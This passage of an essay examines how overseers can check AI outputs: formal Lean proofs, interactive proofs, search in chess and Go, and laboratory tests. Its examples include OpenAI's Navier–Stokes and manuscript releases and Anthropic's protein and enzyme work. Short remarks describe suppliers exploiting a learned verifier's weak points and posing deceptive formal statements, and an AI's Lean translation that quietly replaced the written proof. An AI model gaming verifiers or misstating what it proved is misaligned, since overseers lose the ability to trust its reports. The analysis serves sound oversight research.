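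Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum have proposed training a model to produce evidence along with its answer. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, describe this method as training a model to demonstrate to a fixed verifier that its outputs are correct. Amit and her colleagues call such a model self-proving, and they trained one to compute greatest common divisors and prove that its answers are correct.

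Soundness has an advantage over ordinary accuracy because it holds for each input separately. Suppose a model is right on 99 percent of a test set. The overseer still doesn't know whether a new answer is wrong, and the new question may be unlike anything in the test set or chosen to make the model fail. If the model must also prove each answer to a verifier with a soundness error of one in a million, then on every input the verifier accepts a wrong answer with at most that probability. Training affects how often the model proves a correct answer. If it fails to do so on 10 percent of questions, the overseer needs another way to handle those questions but can still rely on the rest.

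The proof can also be interactive, with the verifier asking questions and the model replying, as in the coin test for graphs. In theory, interaction greatly extends what a fast verifier can check, to every problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But the definition of an interactive proof allows the supplier unlimited computing power, which no trained model has. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) uses interactive proofs to check statistics about a whole model, such as its accuracy, rather than single answers.

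For many tasks, nobody knows how to design a fixed verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day give the example of checking code against a description in ordinary language that is impractical to turn into a formal specification. They train the verifier on labelled examples instead. A verifier with a low average error can still accept wrong code from a supplier who has found its weak points, so they would prefer a low worst-case error. But even a low worst-case error on the labelled examples does not ensure a low error on code the verifier has not seen, so the overseer loses the guarantee that a fixed, sound verifier provides.

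### What a Lean proof settles

Mathematicians can already write their specifications in a formal language. Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. An overseer who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, but still has to confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use "sorry", a keyword that stands in for a missing step.

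Proofs that a computer can check were extremely tedious to produce until very recently, as Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, but AI systems have changed this. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem asks whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found a proof that it can, about 88 hours after the effort began. Work on the problem used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Checking the finished Lean proof doesn't require repeating the search.

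OpenAI published a proof both in ordinary mathematical language and in Lean, but the Lean version may not confirm the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. In one test, they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a wrong proof of a true theorem into Lean. The theorem states that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which follows from the factorization (x − 1)²(x + 1). The written proof used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is negative at x = 0. GPT-6 Astra returned a proof with the right factors, and Lean accepted it.

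An AI system that revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it will stop at any valid proof of the theorem, whether or not that proof follows the written one. Bastounis and colleagues found differences between the Lean code and the written proof in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the written proof bounds the derivatives of a function by assuming control over four further derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean result assumes five and is therefore weaker. The two versions also differ in another bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be correct, though they don't claim it contains an error.

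By early November, mathematicians were still trying to follow the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The difference hardly matters to an overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's lemmas still has to check it, unless the Lean code proves the lemma in the same form.

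### The 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results, and Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry". On 6 October, OpenAI published a less complete batch of 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it grouped into 372 families of related results. The manuscripts came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

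About 42 percent of the main results have formal proofs, according to the repository's figure in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing the website Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said about 50 percent of the results were released without full verification. The figures differ slightly, but by either one, roughly half of the results or more lack a complete machine check. The share with formal proofs can be much lower in a particular field. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

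The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, wasn't surprised that one error had spread to several papers. He thought OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first.

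Results without a Lean proof need human referees, or AI graders that may make mistakes. Human review has been slow, partly because some of the papers are hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), one mathematician says he would have rejected the paper on one of his favourite problems if he had received it as a journal editor. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean check. In late November, Infobae reported that this was still more than half of them. For those proofs, c includes the time of experts who can follow the argument, and each field has few such experts.

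### Whether the statement is the right one

Lean confirms that a complete proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to check that this statement expresses the real problem.

Small differences in definitions can change what a statement means. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (the whole numbers from zero up), it returns zero instead of a negative number, so 3 − 5 = 0. If someone writes a − b = 0 to state that an estimate a equals the true value b, the statement means only that a is no larger than b. A correct proof of it would not show that the estimate is right. Contradictory assumptions are a worse problem, because any conclusion can be proved from them.

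Software specifications have the same weakness. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof of correctness won't reveal that a requirement is missing. The specification also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input.

The committee that reviewed OpenAI's work on the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium Prize problem, dealt almost entirely with this part of the check. The problem asks, in part, whether the theory behind three of the four fundamental forces has a sound mathematical basis. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI compared its Lean formalization of about a million lines with the problem. On 10 November they declared themselves satisfied that the model had solved that part of the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory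 underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They did not claim to fully understand the accompanying 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI had not released, but they didn't need to in order to judge whether the theorem was the right one. The statement and the definitions it relies on can be far shorter than the proof, so comparing them with the problem can take far less work than following the argument.

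It is less clear how far this comparison has gone for two claims made later that month. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He shared the proof as computer code that he said he did not yet fully understand. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a new Navier–Stokes paper. OpenAI's result involves a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, whereas they claim that a fluid can reach infinite speed without one. The two theorems differ, though both could be reported as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

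Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that nobody outside the two teams had reported confirming either formal statement. The newspaper's explainer, *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, agrees about the fluid result but says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified the Riemann proof. The new Navier–Stokes proof also depends on an unreleased numerical certificate, so no outsider can complete the check yet.

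An overseer can reduce the risk by writing the formal statement before the supplier starts work. This may not have happened with OpenAI's October manuscripts. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they doubted that anyone at the company had thought of some of the questions, and suggested the model had posed them itself. When the supplier chooses the statement, the overseer has to consider that it may be deceptive.

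Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithful translation is harder in general than any problem a computer can solve, because a program would have to resolve every ambiguity that mathematical language can contain. Their result concerns a procedure that works on all texts, so a group of experts can still agree that a particular statement matches a particular problem.

### Claims with no known short certificate

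Some true claims are hard to certify even when their meaning is clear. A delivery company can easily check that a route visits every customer and is 900 kilometres long. Checking that no shorter route exists is much harder, because the claim covers every other route. Clever arguments can rule out many routes at once, but no known kind of certificate stays short for every map. Most computer scientists believe that none exists for problems like this, though nobody has proved it.

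It is similarly hard to certify that a program contains no backdoor. Formal proof systems also have a limit. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements without a proof.

A proof of a claim about the physical world also depends on assumptions that no proof can establish. An engineer can prove that a bridge design will carry a given load if the steel has a certain strength, but only a measurement can show whether the steel has that strength.

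## Solving the one case again by search

If an answer comes without a certificate, the overseer may still be able to solve the case independently, at the solving cost s, and compare the results. An overseer who lacks the model's skill can sometimes search instead, generating many possible answers, testing them and keeping the best. The clearest figures comparing search with relearning the skill come from chess.

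### One chess position

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play chess without looking ahead. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates for about 530 million positions. The largest network, with 270 million weights, learned to predict these estimates.

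At 50 milliseconds each, 15.3 billion estimates take 765 million seconds, or 8,854 days. Ruoss and colleagues give 8,864 days, a difference small enough to come from rounding the number of estimates. An overseer who wanted to relearn the skill the same way would need about 24 years of engine time, spread over many processors, and would then have to train the network.

The overseer can check the network's move in one position by running the engine on every legal move. A position has about 30 legal moves, so this takes 1.5 seconds, about 500 million times less engine time than the training data took.

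The engine is also the stronger player. On the Elo scale, which measures chess strength, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. In a tournament between programs, the largest network rated 2,299 and Stockfish, at 50 milliseconds per move, rated 2,711. Stockfish reached 2,935 when it could divide the same 1.5 seconds per position as it chose, focusing on the most promising moves. The network played at grandmaster level against people on Lichess, so an overseer who plays badly could use the engine to catch mistakes made by a network of that strength.

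The overseer should compare the estimated chances of winning, not the moves. In one game, a smaller version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. Both moves win, so an overseer who accepted only the engine's first choice would have rejected a good move. But the network sometimes switched between winning plans until it was no longer winning, so when its five best moves all scored above 99 percent, Ruoss and colleagues double-checked with Stockfish and played the engine's choice.

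Stockfish combines search with a small neural network. It looks ahead through moves and replies, but it can rarely reach the end of the game, so it stops and uses the network to score the positions it has reached. Its developers trained that network on the evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, which used rules of thumb written by people. The 1.5-second check therefore relies on another amortized skill, and it takes so little computation partly because other people had already done the work of developing that skill.

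The engine and the network can also share a mistake. The network learned from Stockfish's estimates, so it may have copied a misjudgement that the engine will repeat when the overseer runs it again. A longer search might expose the mistake. If the search finds a forced checkmate, the overseer no longer has to trust the evaluator, because the winning lines are a certificate that can be checked against the rules of chess.

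### Exchanging training for search in Hex and Go

The chess overseer has an engine stronger than the model. An overseer with a weaker program needs to know how much extra search will make up for the program's lack of training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board.

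Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Jones rated the snapshots by playing them against each other, 1,024 games per pair. The best also played MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to show how far they were from perfect play. During training, each move came from a search of 64 nodes, or positions in the tree of possible continuations. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 nodes for some of the snapshots on the 9×9 board.

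For every tenfold increase in training, a player could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until the search was down to one node. An overseer with a tenth of the model's training would therefore need about 15 times as much search to match it, and one with a hundredth would need about 15², or 225, times as much.

A single search takes far less computation than training. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), a reanalysis of Jones's data, gives about 4.1 million operations per node for one of the networks. A 512-node search then takes about 2 billion operations, while Jones allowed up to 10¹⁷ for a training run on the 9×9 board. Cutting such a run to a tenth would save enough computation for more than 40 million of these searches. The comparison is rough because the per-node and training figures may come from networks of different sizes.

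Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. On reflection, Jones thought the key difference was that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. The same difference allows s to be far below R. But a given network's strength levels off as its search grows, so an overseer can't always make up for too little training by searching longer.

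AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017, shows how much search can add to a well-trained network. For each move, the program runs many simulations. Each simulation follows a path through the tree of possible moves, favouring those that have done well so far and those that the network gives a high probability but the search has seldom tried. The network evaluates the new position at the end of the path, and the program updates the average value of each move that led there.

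Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained the final version of AlphaGo Zero for about 40 days on 29 million games against itself. When the trained network played its most likely move without search, it had an Elo rating of 3,055, slightly below the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. With five seconds of search per move, its rating was 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap implies odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the version with search, though nobody could measure such odds directly.

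An overseer who has the weights can therefore use search to find mistakes in the network's quick answers. The result doesn't show what search could do without the weights, because the search uses the trained network to select moves and evaluate the resulting positions. If the network consistently misevaluates a kind of position, the search may miss the mistake too.

### Giving a language model more attempts

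With a language model, the simplest kind of search is to ask the same question repeatedly and keep an answer that passes a test. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Researchers use pass@k to mean the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, reaching 95 percent takes about 3/p attempts, which is 300 when p is one in a hundred and 3 million when p is one in a million. If p is zero, no number of attempts will help.

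In *FLOP-Efficient Training*, Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026) used repeated attempts to make up for stopping training early. They tested TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, on a set of programming problems. A version saved early in training, given eight attempts per problem, did at least as well as the finished model given one attempt. The early version used 92 percent less training computation, or 85.5 percent less after counting the extra attempts that the researchers ran during training.

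The finished model did better when both versions had the same number of attempts, though sometimes only slightly. In tests of Pythia, another family of models, a 6.9-billion-weight version saved a little over halfway through training solved 12.3 percent of a set of school mathematics problems within eight attempts. The finished model solved 13.2 percent within eight attempts and 2.8 percent with one. With 64 attempts, both versions solved only about 40 percent.

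These savings depend on how many answers the overseer needs. Suppose the overseer pays for a fraction f of the training on D tokens, then makes k attempts at each answer. By the approximation of six operations per weight for a training token and two for a token of use, this saves 6(1 − f)D operations per weight and adds 2(k − 1) for each token of the answer. The saving lasts until the answers add up to

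3(1 − f)D/(k − 1) tokens.

With 8 percent of the training, eight attempts and ten trillion training tokens, that is nearly 8 billion answers of 500 tokens. Amer and colleagues use 6 instead of 3 in this formula because they assume that a training token takes six times as much computation as a token of use. Either way, an overseer with one case to check would save almost 92 percent of the training computation. But it would still have to do the other 8 percent before its first attempt, unless it already had a suitable model.

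Someone who plans to make many attempts should train a smaller model on far more data than the customary 20 tokens per weight, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026). A smaller model can make more attempts with the same computation, but it still needs a training budget. The researchers fitted curves to 106 models of up to 901 million weights and extrapolated well beyond them, so the exact recommendation for a frontier model is uncertain.

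Average accuracy can make repeated attempts look more useful than they are. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of solving each of half the problems in a test and no chance on the rest. Twenty attempts will solve about 49 percent of the problems, but putting the model's average accuracy of 10 percent into the formula predicts 88 percent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that sampling from a model that is too weak mostly repeats its failures. Extra attempts help most when a model is competent at a task but doesn't yet solve most cases.

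There is no single exchange rate between computation in training and computation at the time of answering. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) adopts a hypothesis by Villalobos and Atkinson that performance stays the same if one doubles while the other halves. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's benchmark data to estimate that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good answers, needs 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more at the time of answering. In his online post *How well does RL scale?*, he reads Jones and Epoch AI as implying a much less favourable rate for training as a whole.

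| Source | Reduction in training | Increase per answer that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, measured in Hex | 10 times | about 15 times |
| Amer and colleagues, measured with TinyLlama on code | about 13 times | 8 times |
| *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, hypothesis | 10 times | 10 times |
| *How well does RL scale?*, for training as a whole | 100 times | about 1,000 times |
| Ord, for reinforcement learning only | 10,000 times | about 100 times |

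The figure of 1,000 is higher than the 225 that follows from Jones's own rate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a reply to Ord, describes the data on reinforcement learning as thin and notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. An overseer should test any of these rates on a new kind of task before relying on it there.

### Three hundred dollars per conjecture

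Open mathematical problems show how far a fixed budget goes on very hard single cases. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of 300 dollars and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean.

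A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, for 218 and 247 dollars. The other four models settled none. Astra's failed attempts used 545 to 572 dollars each, more than intended, because Epoch AI initially counted its spending at an older model's prices. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Epoch AI didn't count it because that attempt cost 405 dollars.

The benchmark run cost about 20,000 dollars, or 10,000 for each success. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets, and brought the total to five conjectures for more than 220,000 dollars. Success varied a great deal by problem:

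| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, between two and five at each, and solved none. If the attempts were independent, their average chance of success was probably below 2 percent. The failures are much weaker evidence about any one conjecture, since three in a row would not be surprising even if each attempt had a 50 percent chance of succeeding.

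Suppose a supplier tells an overseer that conjecture 1 is false but gives no proof. The overseer could pay for a search, but 300 dollars would not have covered either of Astra's successes. If the search fails, the overseer still doesn't know whether the claim is true. Chess is easier in this respect because the engine always returns an estimate when its time runs out.

Some of the failures may come from requiring proofs in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem. The written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite. A model could therefore find a correct argument but run out of money while formalising it.

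By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's October release, according to Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). At least 12 of the 17 were conjectures that Astra had not settled in the September results.

Even 220,000 dollars is less than a thousandth of what Epoch AI estimates it cost to train Grok 4. But all of it paid for running a model that already had the skill. An overseer with only the four other models would have found nothing at 300 dollars per conjecture, and the results don't show how much more the overseer would have had to spend.

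### What the overseer needs before searching

To use search, the overseer needs a known objective that separates good candidates from bad ones. Pass@k doesn't measure whether the overseer has one, since it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, even if no one could identify that attempt. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is right, and the overseer's test passes one wrong answer in a hundred. About ten wrong answers will then pass for every right one, and further attempts won't improve the ratio. If the test passed only one wrong answer in a million, about a thousand right answers would pass for every wrong one.

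*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares extra computation during answering with extra training in a simplified mathematical model. Extra computation during answering is the better use of resources when the task is easy enough and the reward model, which scores the candidate answers, is good. This advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

The number of possibilities also must not grow faster than the overseer's budget. With 30 legal moves per position, looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of continuations by 30, so a program that examined all of them would need 900 times the budget to look one move further for each side. Engines avoid most of this work by discarding poor lines early, but doing so safely requires judging lines accurately, an ability they often get from training.

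Jones found similar growth in Hex. Each step up in board size multiplied the minimum training computation for perfect play by seven. If that continued beyond 9×9, a 13×13 board would take about 2,400 times as much computation as a 9×9 board.

Finally, the overseer needs rules or a simulator to work out what each candidate would lead to. A chess engine can play through millions of continuations because the rules determine the position after each move. We have no comparable rules for predicting what a new drug will do in a patient. The overseer could search using a trained model of the human body, but if that model is wrong about the drug, a longer search won't fix the error.

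## Testing an answer by experiment or by waiting for the outcome

An overseer can test a candidate by making it and measuring what it does, even when nobody can work out the result beforehand. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), two versions of Claude designed 1,320 small proteins to latch onto 15 target proteins. Two outside companies made and tested the designs and found 354 that worked, including at least one for 14 of the targets. Nobody had to know in advance which designs would fail or why.

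The cost of such a check depends on more than the price of a trial. As a rough formula,

c ≈ nt + wd + i + pL.

Here n trials cost t each, the overseer waits d days at a cost of w per day, and interpreting the results costs i. The last term is the probability p that testing does lasting damage, multiplied by the size L of that damage. Noisy results require a larger n. Averaging n independent measurements divides the random error by √n, so halving the error takes four times as many trials.

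For the designed proteins, L is close to zero because a protein that fails to bind harms nobody. The delay matters more, since Claude's design sessions ran for a day or two while laboratory testing takes weeks. Some trials are also inconclusive. Anthropic left a sixteenth target out of its results because the target protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately. The test covers only binding, which Anthropic describes as the first step towards a drug.

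### AlphaFold's predictions and the density maps

AlphaFold has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins. To test a prediction, crystallographers make the protein, crystallize it and pass X-rays through the crystal. They use the scattered X-rays to compute a three-dimensional map of electron density, then check whether the predicted atoms fit it.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental maps for 102 proteins. They computed the maps from X-ray data and AlphaFold's predictions, without using the structures that the original crystallographers had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Any bias in the maps should therefore have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, the average correlation with the maps was 0.56 for the predictions and 0.86 for the deposited structures.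 Some predictions had the right local shape but were bent overall, and correcting for this raised the predictions' average to 0.67.

A protein is a chain of units called residues, and AlphaFold gives each residue a confidence score from 0 to 100. Terwilliger and colleagues measured how far each residue's predicted position was from its position in the deposited structure. For comparison, they measured how much the structure of the same protein differs between two kinds of crystal. The distances are in ångströms, and a typical carbon–carbon bond is about 1.5 ångströms long.

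| AlphaFold's confidence | Median difference (ångströms) | Residues off by more than 2 ångströms |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 | 33% |
| below 70 | 3.5 | 77% |
| same protein in two kinds of crystal | 0.3 | 5% |

The confidence score is a useful guide on average, but the overseer can't use it to identify the tenth of high-confidence residues that are far off. The sample was also unusually favourable. AlphaFold assigned very high confidence to 86 percent of the sample's residues, compared with 36 percent across all human proteins.

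The researchers also examined side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from the main chain. Among residues with a score of at least 70, 20 percent of the side chains differed substantially from the deposited structure, and 7 percent were clearly incompatible with the map. In one protein, the average density at the deposited position of a side chain was 2.8 units, compared with 0.1 at the predicted position. The map's uncertainty was 0.8 units per point, and the side chain covered about four independent points, so the standard error of the average was about 0.4, and the difference of 2.7 is nearly seven times that. The published papers on these proteins discussed 733 residues, and 7 percent of those were also incompatible with the map.

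Whether such errors matter depends on how the structure will be used. A biologist comparing distantly related proteins can tolerate an error of one ångström, but the same error could mislead a chemist fitting a drug into the protein's binding pocket.

*The rapid developments of membrane protein structure biology* calls experimental structure determination "costly and laborious". Biologists use the same experiments to find a structure when they have no prediction, so c is close to s here. Both are still far below R, since AlphaFold was trained on structures that researchers had collected over decades. A single new experiment can test one prediction without repeating that work. It also doesn't require the explanation of folding that an overseer would need to acquire all of the model's knowledge.

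A prediction can make its own experimental test easier. X-ray detectors record the strength of the scattered waves but not their phases, which crystallographers need to compute an electron density map. They can estimate the phases from a similar structure. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions have provided these estimates in difficult cases where every model derived from the Protein Data Bank had failed. A roughly correct prediction can therefore help the overseer compute the map that reveals its remaining errors.

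### New crystals and misread powders

In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its model GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. The same year, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. At 58 targets every 17 days, the A-Lab would need roughly 1,800 years to try all of GNoME's crystals.

Cheetham and Seshadri examined GNoME's computed predictions and found little evidence that they were at once new, credible and useful, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Leeman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had misidentified the products of its experiments or made compounds that were already known.

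The A-Lab's robots did make and measure the powders, but the dispute was over what the measurements meant. X-rays scattered from a powder produce a pattern of peaks, and software looks for a crystal structure that would produce the same pattern. A model may predict a new crystal in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions, but a known material in which the same metals share those positions at random can produce a very similar pattern. If both structures fit equally well, the measurement gives no reason to prefer the new crystal, however precise it is. An overseer who tests only the predicted structure will see a good fit and may accept the prediction.

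In 2026, the A-Lab researchers published a correction. As *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* summarises it, they maintained that their original conclusion was correct for 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. This lowers the success rate from 71 percent to 63 percent, or 36 compounds from 57 targets. The correction supports most of the identifications, but it comes from the team that made them. The researchers also limited the claim of novelty to materials that were new to the prediction platform. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) lists the correction with "inorganic materials" in its title, in place of the 2023 paper's "novel materials".

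An X-ray pattern cannot show that a compound is new. Someone has to search the literature for it, including under other names and in slightly different forms. The same issue came up with MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures. A 2026 critique in *Materials Horizons* reported that MatterGen had predicted compounds that were already in its training data.

Interpreting a result takes less skill when the instrument measures the property the overseer wants. A robotic system called Rainbow ran 3,648 syntheses of tiny light-emitting crystals and optimised how efficiently they emitted light and how pure the light's colour was. An overseer who wants a crystal that glows a certain colour can measure the light directly, without first working out how the crystal's atoms are arranged.

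A model can also help interpret a test, but then the overseer relies on another amortized skill. Chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) to confirm which molecule they have made. A routine scan takes two or three minutes, while Anthropic estimates that analyzing the sample, including a second test for purity, takes half an hour to an hour. Claude Opus 5 processed one scan in 23 minutes and flagged four peaks that might belong to a certain kind of hydrogen. If they did, adding heavy water should make them shrink or disappear. Given the results of that follow-up test, Claude first reported that all four had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. Its corrected conclusion matched that of the laboratory's chemist, but an overseer who read only the first report would have been wrong about the molecule even though the measurement was sound.

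### Anthropic's enzyme system

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Claude had found what appeared to be a new system, which Anthropic named ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a gene for a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and a row of short DNA repeats like those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

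In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) describes how AI agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours and sent 19 reports to human reviewers. Anthropic's scientists then tested one of the finds. They reanalysed published data on a virus-infected bacterium and found that the repeats produced short RNAs, which made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that they also found short RNAs when they put the repeats into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium.

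These tests are good evidence that cells copy the repeats into RNA. They don't show that the enzyme works, that it acts on those RNAs, that it interacts with the neighbouring protein, or what the system does for the virus. Nobody has shown that the system can edit genes, and these experiments didn't test whether it can. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company suspected it "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Scripps News reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that shares in gene-editing companies fell soon after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to that possibility.

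Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his group had been studying the same system for years, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he says he first identified the enzymes in 2022, and that his group found the associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same published data that Anthropic reanalysed. The group had not published these results, but Mestre had shared drafts of his thesis and a manuscript with Claude.

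Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company had acknowledged from the start that the enzyme was known, and claimed only the repeats and the neighbouring protein as new. Mestre says he cannot prove that his data reached the model, and thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists guided the search with more prior knowledge than the announcement suggested. A 2023 patent application names him as an inventor, but Perfil notes that the application doesn't establish that anyone had already characterised the complete system.

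No experiment on *E. coli* could settle who found the system first or how much Claude did alone. Dated drafts could help answer the first question, and records of the search and the training data could help answer the second. If the two groups found the same thing, Mestre's work makes the biological result more credible. But their agreement about the infection data is weaker evidence than two separate experiments would be, because any flaw in the data could have misled both groups. The groups also disagree about what they found. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says the system is nothing like CRISPR and belongs to a known class of enzymes called retrons.

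### Forecasts

Anyone can check a forecast by waiting. The check takes almost no work, but a single outcome reveals surprisingly little when the forecast is a probability. One standard measure, the Brier score, is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

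The first term on the right is zero when the forecaster reports the true probability, so exaggeration raises the expected score. The second term comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove.

Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. One model assigns it a probability of 70 percent and another assigns 90 percent. The first model has the lower expected squared error, 0.21 against 0.25. But if the event happens, the second model's squared error is 0.01 and the first's is 0.09. The worse forecaster therefore looks better seven times out of ten, and the overseer needs many outcomes to tell which model is better.

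The outcome of a forecast is usually known too late to help with the decision that prompted the forecast. The overseer does gain a track record, which helps with the next forecast only if the model is as reliable there as it was on the earlier ones. The overseer can avoid the delay by asking about past events, but then has to make sure that the training data didn't include the outcomes.

Many useful forecasts also depend on which action someone chooses. A model might estimate a patient's chance of recovery at 90 percent with surgery and 60 percent with a drug. If the patient has surgery and recovers, nobody learns whether the drug would have worked. Doctors can compare the two treatments by assigning many patients to them at random, but this tests the average effect, not the forecast for one patient.

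### Actions that nobody can reverse

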